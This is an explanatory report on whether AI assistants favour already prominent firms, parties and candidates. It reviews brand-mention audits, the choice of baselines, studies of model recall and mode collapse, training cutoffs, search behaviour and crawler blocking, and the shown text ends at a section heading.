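# Do AI assistants entrench already prominent candidates, parties and firms?

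## The claim, its steps and how to test it

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which insurer, hotel or candidate for governor to choose. An assistant usually replies with a few names and some reasons, whereas a search engine returns a page of links and a ballot paper lists every candidate. Critics argue that assistants mostly name firms, parties and candidates that are already prominent, meaning the ones people write about and search for most. Critics also say the extra attention then helps them stay ahead of newer or smaller rivals.

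An assistant's answer to a shopping question has room for only a handful of brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 questions in Italian to three assistants, including which motorbike liability insurance to choose. Across 19,200 answers, they counted 1,176 brands that at least one assistant had mentioned five times or more. When it searched the web, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drew on an average of 4.6 sources per answer. Most brands were absent from most answers. Even among the most popular fifth, the average brand appeared in only 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the assistant.

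The voting question comes from California, where 61 people ran for governor in 2026. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat from the city of Corona, uploaded a ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, he ended up with two names, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, asked Claude how to vote strategically between them, and filled in the whole ballot in under half an hour. Becerra is a former US health secretary and Steyer a billionaire who once ran for president, so both were well known before the race began. They may also have been the best matches for his views. The story alone doesn't show whether he ended up with them because of their fame or their views, and the same problem arises throughout this subject. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, suggests in the same article that current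 tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

### How a name gets into an answer

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment at a time) by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and choosing one. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to the words that come next in its training text, an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing. If the names of three insurers often appear in that text near phrases about reliable motorbike cover, the model becomes likely to name them when a user asks for a motorbike insurer.

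Model memory is what a model can say from training alone, without searching the web. It stops at the training cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends. A party founded a month after the cutoff is absent from model memory, however many seats it has won since. A further round of training, on examples and ratings of good answers, shapes how the assistant behaves, including when it declines to answer.

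Many assistants also search the web. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, the software passes text from those pages to the model, and the model writes an answer using both that text and its memory. How often assistants search depends on the product. With search available, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of Monaco and colleagues' tests and Perplexity in all of them, but Gemini 3.6 Flash searched in only 44%. Memory can still influence the results when a model searches. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any pages, and the test questions named no brands, so any brand name in that query comes from the model's memory.

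A firm or party can show up in an answer in three ways, and studies count different ones. A mention means its name appears in the text, a citation means its website appears among the sources, and a recommendation means the answer advises choosing it. Mentions often occur without citations. In 36.2% of the mentions that Monaco and colleagues could check, the brand's name appeared only on other people's pages, so an answer can make a brand visible without sending anyone to its site.

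### Five steps

The claim that assistants entrench the prominent is really five claims in a row.

1. Names that people write about more are easier for a model to produce. Experiments bear on this when they relate a name's frequency in text to what a model can say about it.
2. Assistants therefore name prominent firms, parties and candidates more often than they are due. Audits of brands, party advice and candidate lists test this, and they disagree. Several found newcomers missing, while others found small parties gaining and large ones passed over. The Hungarian and Japanese elections of 2026 add cases with new parties.
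3. They do so more than the search engines they replace. Only audits that put comparable questions to both can show it.
4. People act on the answers, with their money or their votes. Usage figures and experiments on persuasion bear on this.
5. The gains bring more text and more sales or votes, so the lead lasts. A snapshot of answers cannot settle this, because the claim is about feedback over time.

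A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. If assistants favour big brands, but no more than Google does, there is no reason to expect a switch from Google to assistants to change who wins. Assistants could also mislead voters in one election without the damage carrying over to the next. Entrenchment requires the last step, which holds only where extra attention feeds back into what assistants later say, and does so faster than rivals can catch up.

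The persuasion evidence also needs careful handling, because it comes from experiments on arguments about policy. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes experiments in which messages written by language models on topics such as tax policy were as persuasive as messages written by ordinary people. In a test of nineteen models on more than 700 political issues, the models persuaded mainly by including many factual claims. Leaving a candidate off a shortlist involves no argument, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

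### Incumbency before AI

Officeholders and market leaders had advantages long before AI assistants existed. In elections, incumbency advantage is the extra support that a candidate or party gets because it already holds the seat. Strong candidates win seats and would have kept winning anyway, so counting how often incumbents win does not measure this advantage. The standard solution is to compare districts that a party barely won with districts it barely lost. Luck largely decided those races, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, and any gap between them in the party's vote at the next election is an effect of holding the seat. The economist David Lee (2008), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, found a gap of about eight percentage points of the vote. His estimate is for the party, so it includes any advantage that comes from the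 sitting member.

In markets, the advantage consists mainly of reputation and entry barriers. Buyers usually can't judge an insurance policy or a face cream by inspecting it, so they use a known name in place of a record of past performance. Entry barriers are costs that newcomers bear and established firms don't, or no longer do. Monaco and colleagues argue that assistants add a new barrier, since a firm may rank lower simply because it started after the model was trained. They liken this to the "cold start" problem in older recommendation software, which cannot place a product that nobody has rated yet. Their experiment used invented brand names rather than real young firms, so applying its results to real firms is an inference. They list a test on real firms as future work.

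A challenger can be very prominent, though people who worry about assistants often equate prominence with incumbency. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, studied Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal before the 2024 European Parliament election. In all of them except Poland, news media gave radical-right parties more attention than their electoral weight would suggest. An assistant that followed the news in those four countries would boost parties that were mostly outside government. So if step 2 is true, we should expect assistants to help whoever gets written about, which will sometimes be a challenger.

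### Four things that look alike

If an assistant leaves a small new party out of its advice, at least four faults could be the cause, and each needs its own test.

| Fault | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity bias | Well-known names appear more often than a stated baseline warrants | Count mentions over many questions and compare them with the baseline |
| Familiarity bias | An offer ranks higher because the model knows the name on it | Swap the name on an otherwise identical page |
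| Out-of-date knowledge | The answer describes the world before the training cutoff | Ask about events on either side of the cutoff, with web search off and on |
| Ideological lean | The answers favour one side of politics | Compare parties of similar prominence on different sides |

Monaco and colleagues' experiment found familiarity bias in models' product rankings, but no measurable popularity bias among real brands. Four models ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked higher under a real brand than under an invented one, but a more popular real brand did no better than a less popular one. Their audit of ordinary shopping questions did find more mentions for more popular brands, so popularity may matter more for getting onto the list than for a brand's place on it.

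Turning on web search helps to show whether outdated knowledge is why an assistant favours prominent names. If it omits a party only because the party was founded after the model was trained, search should correct the omission. In the shopping audit, turning on search did not change the tilt towards popular brands, which is evidence against outdated knowledge as the cause.

Ideological lean can work against popularity bias. Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT mentioned Green parties more than most benchmarks would predict. It mentioned the large mainstream parties of left and right somewhat less than their benchmarks would predict, though this difference was not statistically significant. A preference for the biggest names does not explain this pattern.

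### Choosing a baseline

Anyone who says an assistant names a candidate, party or firm too often is comparing its answers with the share of attention that would have been right. That share is the baseline, and sometimes the verdict depends entirely on it.

Suppose four parties, A to D, won 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes at the last election, and received 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of news coverage. A hundred voters each ask an assistant for one recommendation. It recommends A to 50 of them, B to 30, C to 15 and D to 5. Dividing a party's share of recommendations by its baseline share (of votes or of coverage) gives a ratio. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and a higher ratio means the assistant favours the party relative to that baseline.

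| Party | Recommendations | Against equal shares (25% each) | Against votes | Against media coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50/25 = 2.0 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/50 = 1.0 |
| B | 30 | 30/25 = 1.2 | 30/30 = 1.0 | 30/30 = 1.0 |
| C | 15 | 15/25 = 0.6 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 15/15 = 1.0 |
| D | 5 | 5/25 = 0.2 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

Whether the same 100 recommendations count as neutral depends on the baseline. Compared with equal shares, A gets twice as many as it should and D gets a fifth. Compared with votes, the tilt is milder, but A still gets 2.5 times as many recommendations per vote as D. Compared with media coverage, there is no tilt. To make the answers neutral, an engineer would have to redirect 30 of the recommendations under equal shares, 10 under votes and none under media coverage.

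The result also depends on the choice of measure. C and D each fall five points short of their vote share, which is a quarter of C's share and half of D's. Their losses are therefore equal if an auditor reports differences in percentage points, but D, the smallest party, loses most if the auditor reports ratios.

Damião and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with several baselines and found that it mentioned the radical right too often relative to polls and past election results, but not relative to media coverage.

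Equal shares don't reward past success, and for some questions they are clearly correct. States United's *AI and Elections* includes the voter question "Who is on the ballot for governor?", which has a complete right answer. CyberScoop quotes the complaint that assistants name only the Republican and the Democrat, so "the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running". We don't need a theory of fair exposure to call that a bad answer. The case for equal shares is much weaker for recommendations. Among California's 61 candidates, equal shares would send 1.6% of voters to each, including those who hardly campaigned. A party could also double its share by splitting in two.

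Past votes are public and hard to dispute, and they measure the support that parties really had. But they miss changes since the last election. A party that did not exist then has a baseline of zero, so any mention of it is infinitely more than its share. The European benchmark in Damião and colleagues' study was the 2019 result, which was five years old by the time of the vote. Polls avoid most of this problem because they pick up new parties and recent shifts. However, they are noisy for small parties, and if media coverage affects the polls, a poll baseline partly reflects the media's judgment.

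Media coverage is the natural baseline for measuring what the assistant itself adds. Models learn from news text and search engines return news pages, so an assistant that matches the coverage repeats any imbalance in it without increasing it. But the imbalance itself may be the problem. In the example, D has 10% of the voters but 5% of the coverage, so an assistant that matches the coverage passes D's disadvantage on to people who may have turned to it to look beyond the headlines.

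Under the policy match standard, an assistant should suggest the party that best suits the voter, regardless of how much attention that party has earned. Voting advice applications do this openly, using a questionnaire and a published method to match a voter's views to parties' positions. This seems the best standard for a voter who asks for advice, but it has to be checked voter by voter, because an assistant could recommend each party to the right number of people and still send every person to the wrong party. Matching is also harder for a new party, which may have few published positions, and someone has to decide how much each issue weighs. People do not vote on positions alone, and a policy match does not answer tactical questions. For example, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude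 suggested the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman.

For firms, the closest counterpart is the criterion that Monaco and colleagues call equal rank at equal content. If two pages describe the same product in the same words, the name at the top should not change their order. This holds merit constant, so a gap in rank can't be explained by the famous product being better. The counter-argument is that a name carries information that the page leaves out. Monaco and colleagues grant that established brands often come with more trust, better quality control and more satisfied customers. A careful human adviser would hesitate over an insurer nobody had heard of, even with a perfect brochure. The criterion is therefore better at showing that a name has an effect than at showing that the effect is unjustified.

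It also leaves open how mentions should be spread over a real market, and the choice of baseline changes the conclusion as sharply as in the example of the four parties. Monaco and colleagues measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians search for its name on Google. With web search off, a tenfold rise in those searches went with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers. They call this popularity bias, and it is if the baseline is an equal share for every brand. But if mentions were proportional to searches, a brand with ten times the searches of one that appeared in 1 answer out of 100 would appear in 10. The measured slope implies about 1.9, so by that standard the assistants spread mentions more evenly than searches are spread. However, the count excluded brands that no assistant mentioned at least five times, so the firms that assistants neglect most are missing from it.

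No single baseline works for all five steps. Policy match is the baseline for judging whether a voter got good advice, and media coverage is the baseline for testing whether an assistant increases an existing imbalance. Testing whether the move from search to assistants changes anything requires a comparison with what a search engine returns for a similar question. A study that reports a "bias" needs to state the baseline, because the result is incomplete without it.

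Testing the claim also requires a reliable count, which takes more than one answer. Metaxa and Engler point out that assistants vary their wording at random, change without notice when developers adjust them, and increasingly tailor answers to what they have stored about the user. Past answers cannot be recovered unless somebody recorded them at the time. To allow for the randomness, Monaco and colleagues asked every question ten times under each condition, but they used the developers' programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps that shoppers use. Damião and colleagues had only 128 assistant answers for the 2024 European election, from two assistants and five countries, so their findings about ChatGPT are much less firm than their findings about search engines, which rest on 1,455 result pages.

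### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a February survey of 5,119 people for the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). It is hard to tell how many of them use chatbots to shop.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI tools rose 91% in a year and 1,373% over two years, so they grew nearly eightfold in the year to Cyber Monday 2025 and slightly less than doubled in the next. These visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from elsewhere, up from 17% a year earlier, though people who click through from an assistant may already have been closer to buying. Adobe doesn't give the share of all visits that came from AI tools. It also counts only clicks on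 links, which leaves out shoppers who read a recommendation and then walk into a store.

Surveys of shoppers contradict each other. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey by the marketing firm Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI while shopping for the holidays. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to, up from 49% in 2025. Sataua's *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026) reports that only 17% of the bank's respondents planned to compare prices or deals with AI and 14% to look for gift ideas. Both surveys asked about intentions. The bank asked its question the same way in both years, so its trend is somewhat informative, but it has no data on what shoppers then did.

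The best estimate of how many people use AI chatbots for election information is lower than the publicity suggests. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults were doing so in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), which covers the same Pew survey, reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, a rough estimate because the sample included only 427 such users. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and older.

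Other polls give higher numbers for broader questions. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. They also cite a finding that 13% of eligible voters in Britain used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election. The British figure covers the last days of a campaign, when late deciders start looking things up, and Pew's survey closed too early to record this. Even so, 63% of the 1,000 US adults polled in April for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

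Figures on chatbot use exclude the AI summaries at the top of search results, which six in ten American adults read, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A voter who searches for a candidate on Google and reads the summary has received an answer from an AI assistant, but may well tell a pollster that they never use one.

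## How a name's frequency in text affects what assistants say

Prominence can affect an answer through the names a model recalls, the ones it picks, the date its training text ends, the search queries it writes, and the websites that admit or block search engines. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have retrained a model to show that the amount of text about a fact affects whether the model can recall it. Others have shown that assistants' models overuse their most likely answer, but the tests used abstract options rather than brands. The evidence that a model's memory affects its web searches is correlational, and the effects of training cutoffs and blocked websites are mostly inferred from how the systems work.

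### Recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia set. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best where there were fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the rare questions weren't simply harder.

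To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

It also mattered whether the two names appeared together. When they shared fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone did not predict accuracy. If the same is true of firms, an insurer's overall fame matters less than how often people write about it in connection with motorbike cover.

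*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

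That estimate now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled only if the model usually answered four differently worded questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

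Popularity still made a large difference to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. When it could reason before answering, these figures rose to about 96% and 83%, which narrowed the gap. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so the results don't cover firms or candidates too new or too small to have a page.

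Requests for recommendations may also be hard for models to answer. A typical web page names a firm and then describes what it sells, but a shopper describes a need and asks for a name. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at questions that reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, the reversed questions were no harder. So a model may have learned what a small insurer does and still fail to recall its name.

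Models do even worse at producing complete lists. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure questions with more than one right answer. The three strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, almost always gave at least one right answer but gave the complete set only about half the time. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they could about subjects with Wikipedia pages. GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts for the most popular subjects and 24% for the least popular. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, which told models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones.

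Web search can supply names that a model cannot recall. In the PopQA tests, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that could look up a Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 on questions about the least popular subjects. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that search matters most where brands are obscure. They collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity daily for 90 days in two American markets. One was home internet, which a few large brands dominate. The other was software that helps architecture and engineering firms win business, a market with many small vendors. Without search, ChatGPT's model named the internet providers they tracked for 61% to 72% of questions, but the software vendors for only 2% to 16%. The odds that a ChatGPT answer named a software vendor were 40 times as high if the answer cited an outside page that named the vendor, but only 4 times as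 high for internet providers.

Search therefore helps obscure names get into answers, but it does not necessarily reduce the overall tilt. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, the tilt was just as strong with search on.

### Filling a short list

Suppose that text about motorbike insurance mentions fourteen firms. Firm A gets 20% of the mentions, B 15%, C 10%, and the other eleven 5% each. The table gives the share of answers that would name each firm under three ways of choosing.

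| Firm | Share of mentions in text | One name, drawn in proportion | Three different names, drawn in proportion | Always the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 42% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Each of the other eleven | 5% | 5% | 16% | 0% |

If the model draws one name in proportion to mentions, every firm's expected share of answers equals its share of the text. If it draws three different names this way, A appears 3.3 times as often as a small firm instead of 4 times, because A can't fill two places on the same list. But if the model always names the three most frequent firms, those firms get 100% of the answers with 45% of the mentions, and the other eleven, which together had most of the mentions, are never named. A short list therefore concentrates attention only if the model favours its most likely names when filling it.

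Training on human preferences is one reason why assistants might favour names that appear often in text. After a model has learned from web text, people compare pairs of its answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that raters tend to favour the answer that the model was already more likely to give, even when both answers are equally correct. Researchers call this tendency "typicality bias" and the resulting loss of variety "mode collapse".

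Even a slight preference among raters for typical answers can have a large effect. A common form of preference training ideally makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Here r is the reward, which represents the raters' approval, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose all the answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus for typicality equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability. The new probability is then proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β.

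If α equals β, that power is 2, so in the insurance example we square each firm's share. This gives 400 for A, 225 for B, 100 for C and 25 for each small firm, for a total of 1,000. A's share doubles to 40%, C's stays at 10%, and each small firm's halves to 2.5%. We made up the value of α, and Zhang and colleagues' finding is about answers in general, so applying it to brand names is an inference.

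In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose among five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. In 200 attempts, it chose the 40% option every time. When they asked it to describe distributions of this kind instead of drawing from them, its descriptions were nearly accurate.

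Jang and colleagues also studied OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of its training. For each version, the researchers measured what share of its choices would have to change to match the target probabilities. The share was 24% after training on ordinary text, 32% after training on example answers, 41% after preference training and 44% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Human preferences can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch grew before preference training and also grew in a Mistral model whose developers describe no training on human feedback.

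Researchers disagree about how much the earlier stages contribute. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training on example answers preserves variety and preference training reduces it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on example answers can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

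Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found a similar pattern when models recommended products rather than chose among abstract options. They asked six models, with web search off, for up to five brands of cordless drill, 40 times each. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists, so no other brand appeared in any of them.

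Craftsman, a large American tool brand, was among those left out. It appeared in 35% of lists when the prompts described realistic home users and their needs, and in 81% when they used language from Craftsman's own marketing. So the models had learned about Craftsman, but a plain request for a drill did not bring up the name. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it.

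The drill lists only partly support the claim about prominence. Across the five product categories that Malthouse and colleagues tested, the number of Google searches for a brand was the best predictor of how prominently models recommended it. Consumer surveys of how readily a brand comes to mind predicted little outside the cruise category. Craftsman and Black+Decker are household names in America, but no model listed either in response to the plain request. The researchers also warn that searches and recommendations may both reflect something else, such as consumer interest.

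The brands a model ranks highest also change from question to question. In Chen and Koudas's data, when two brands both appeared in answers to a question, the same one came ahead of the other about 80% of the time. Giving each brand a separate score for each question predicted these orderings noticeably better than giving it a single score. A specialist firm can therefore be the default answer to one question and missing from the answers to another, which is some protection against the same few firms winning everywhere.

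### After the training cutoff

A model without web search misses firms founded after its training cutoff, and it names older firms based on the reputation they had then. This follows from how training works. The practical effect of this delay is less clear, because it depends on how often developers release new models and how often assistants search the web.

The disadvantage can also begin before the cutoff, because training text accumulates over many years. Suppose an established insurer has had 1,000 articles written about it in each of the past ten years, while a newcomer has had 3,000 in its first year, just before the cutoff. The newcomer is getting three times as much coverage, but it accounts for only 23% of the articles about the two firms. If coverage of both continued at the same rate, the newcomer would match the insurer's total four and a half years after its launch. This calculation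 assumes that every article counts equally, but a developer could give recent text more weight.

The delay helps whoever was prominent earlier, including firms and parties now in decline. For many subjects it hardly matters. Giordano and Razniewski sampled 100 subjects from Wikipedia and judged that the facts about three quarters of them will never change or are unlikely to. The delay matters more in party politics and consumer markets, where an answer that was right a year ago may now leave out the party leading the polls.

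Web search is the obvious remedy, but assistants don't always use it, and when they do, the model still generates the search terms.

### Searches written from memory

If a user asks which cruise to book and the model searches for two cruise lines by name, most of the results will probably be about those two. A smaller line may have a better offer, but its page is less likely to appear because the search didn't include its name.

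Monaco and colleagues measured what share of the brands in GPT-5.5's answers were already in its first search, where any brand name must come from memory. In travel, the share was 7% for the least popular fifth of brands and 45% for the most popular fifth. In insurance, it rose from 1% to 8%. They report a significant rise in only these two of their four sectors.

Chen and Koudas tested the role of memory more directly. With search off, they asked the small model behind their ChatGPT answers which brands it would recommend for each home-internet question. Then they turned search on and recorded its queries. ChatGPT included a brand's name in its searches in 67% of cases if the model had recommended the brand from memory, compared with 11% for other brands. Among pages with the same rank in the search results, the odds of a citation were also 1.6 times as high for pages from websites that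 the model had named from memory.

Assistants differ in how often they search this way. In the home-internet market, 28% of ChatGPT's queries contained a brand that the user had not named, compared with 5% of Gemini's. In the software market, where ChatGPT's model had learned few of the names, only 3% of its queries did. There it found vendors in a first round of results, then often searched for them by name. An unknown firm can get into an answer this way if the first round turns up a page about it.

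The correlation doesn't prove that memory causes the extra exposure. Brands that a model names from memory also tend to be larger, with more pages about them and more links to those pages, so they might do well in any search. Chen and Koudas present the full chain, from memory to query to retrieved page to citation, as a hypothesis, and suggest testing models' memories again after updates. A cleaner experiment would run the same search with and without the brand name and compare the answers.

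Assistants can also produce a name from memory, without any help from search. Chen and Koudas found that for 46% of the brands that ChatGPT introduced, no page cited in the answer named the brand. Monaco and colleagues found that 95.5% of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared in at least one source that its search returned. The results may differ because the two teams tested different models and because Chen and Koudas checked only cited pages. In their tests, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited only 3, so some of the names without a supporting citation may have come from pages it read but didn't cite. The 46% therefore probably overestimates the share of names that come from memory alone.

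Monaco and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 answered the same question twice, the more similar its searches were, the more similar the brands it mentioned. The relationship was almost as strong as the one between the similarity of its searches and the similarity of its sources. They had expected little relationship for brands, because they thought brands come mostly from memory. Search results evidently influence which brands an answer names, though memory may influence the search.

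### Blocked and open websites

ChatGPT can cite only pages that its search finds. All 22,315 citations that Chen and Koudas checked in the home-internet market led to pages that ChatGPT's own searches had returned. They did not test websites that block AI companies, but their result implies that ChatGPT can't cite a page if the block keeps its search from reaching it.

AI companies and search engines collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, or block them. Blocking a crawler that gathers training text means later models learn less from the site, while blocking one that feeds live search should remove the site's pages from answers much sooner. Assistants then draw on other sites instead, so an organisation that keeps its pages open, as the Japanese Communist Party does, may gain because others have closed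 theirs.

Blocking AI crawlers probably hurts a well-known firm less than an obscure one. Assistants can name a famous brand from their training data or from other people's pages about it. A small software vendor depends on assistants finding it through search, and if few other sites write about it, its own pages may be the only ones a search can find.

A site can also bar most crawlers and still appear prominently in an assistant's answers. Chen and Koudas did not download pages from Reddit because the site disallows automated access. Yet Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations in the home-internet data, presumably because Google has access that an ordinary crawler lacks.

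Firms and candidates don't control all the pages that make them visible to assistants. If a local newspaper blocks AI crawlers, an assistant may lose access to most of what anyone has written about a candidate for town council. A candidate for governor would lose little coverage, because hundreds of other pages cover the race.

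## Which firms assistants recommend

Researchers who audit ordinary answers, without altering products or names, agree that assistants name well-known firms more often than little-known ones. Among the firms that assistants name, the number of mentions varies much less than Google searches or revenue. The bigger gap is between these firms and the ones assistants never name, which made up most of the market in two large restaurant studies.

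### A day of shopping questions in Italy

Monaco and colleagues put 20 questions in each of four sectors (insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport) to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, with web search on and off. They chose commercial Google searches by Italians that named no brand, and a language model turned each search into a question, such as which padel racket is best. They asked each question on its own and after each of three short descriptions of the buyer, and collected all 19,200 answers on 14 October 2026.

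They then sorted the brands into fifths by the number of Google searches for their names. With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand, depending on the assistant. An equal split would give that fifth 20% of the total, so these ratios imply it got between 28% and 56%.

Web search hardly changed the overall tilt toward popular brands. Brands with ten times as many Google searches got, on average, 0.89 more mentions per 100 answers when assistants searched the web and 0.87 more when they answered from memory, a difference well within the margin of error. More popular brands tended to get more mentions in 23 of the 24 combinations of assistant, sector and search setting. But the correlation never exceeded 0.47, so popularity leaves much of the variation between brands unexplained. The pattern was weaker for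 citations, where it was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations.

The near-identical averages hide changes in opposite directions. The table shows the four cases in which turning on web search made a significant difference.

| Assistant and sector | Extra mentions per 100 answers for ten times the searches, web search off | Web search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, insurance | 0.71 | 1.52 |
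| Perplexity, insurance | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, travel | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity, sport | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Without web search, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, so it showed hardly any bias towards popular ones. When it could search, it named insurers and favoured the popular ones. In travel and sport, searching helped less popular brands a little. Web search can therefore increase or reduce popularity bias, and a result from one sector may not hold in another.

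Describing the buyer generally weakened the tilt toward firms that people search for more. With no description, firms with ten times as many searches got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. This difference fell to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, and to 0.85 when the researchers changed only that buyer's attitude to price. When they changed the buyer's family situation or experience, it was 0.89, which was not significantly lower. In sport, the tilt weakened with all three assistants for a parent of young children who had just taken up exercise and had little to spend. GPT-5.5's figure, for example, fell from 1.64 to 1.04. The results for insurance were less consistent. For a buyer willing to pay more for quality, Gemini's figure fell from 3.56 to 2.22, but GPT-5.5's rose from 0.91 to 1.59.

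Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description makes a request more specific, so the assistant has to match brands to a budget instead of listing the best-known names. If so, shoppers who explain what they need will see less popularity bias than those who don't.

### Mentions compared with searches

Whether 1.4 to 2.8 times the average is a lot depends on how much more popular those brands are. Monaco and colleagues don't report the search volume of each fifth or compare it with mentions, but their appendix has enough data for a rough estimate.

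With web search on, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another tended to get more mentions, by 0.55 times the average brand's mention rate. For 24 of the questions, the appendix also compares the search volumes of one of the best-known brands that assistants mentioned and the least-known one. The typical gap was about 240-fold, or 2.38 tenfold steps, so the expected difference in mentions is 2.38 × 0.55, or about 1.3 times the average rate. If the two brands lie equally far above and below the average, the better-known one would get 1.65 times the average and the other 0.35 times, a nearly fivefold difference.

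By this estimate, attention from assistants is much less concentrated than public interest. However, Google searches for a name exaggerate a big brand's share of interest in any one product. Italians search for Adidas more than 400 times as often as for Nox, a maker of padel rackets, but most people searching for Adidas are presumably not looking for a racket. Both brands were among those that assistants mentioned most when asked for a padel racket, and mentioning them in proportion to searches would have been bad advice.

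The format of the answers also evens things out, because even the most famous brand can take only one place on a list.

The biggest limitation is the cutoff of five mentions for including a brand. Monaco and colleagues looked up search volumes only for brands that reached it, so their data can't be used to count the small insurers or tour operators the assistants ignored. Including those firms would add many brands with few searches and almost no mentions, which would probably make the tilt toward heavily searched brands look steeper. Even within the sample, raising the cutoff to ten mentions increased the figure for answers from memory from 0.87 to 1.05.

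Popularity may also reflect quality. If people search for a running shoe because it is good, an assistant that recommends good shoes will favour popular ones even if it gives no weight to fame. An audit of ordinary answers can't show whether the assistant favours a shoe for its quality or its fame.

### Large brands that never appear

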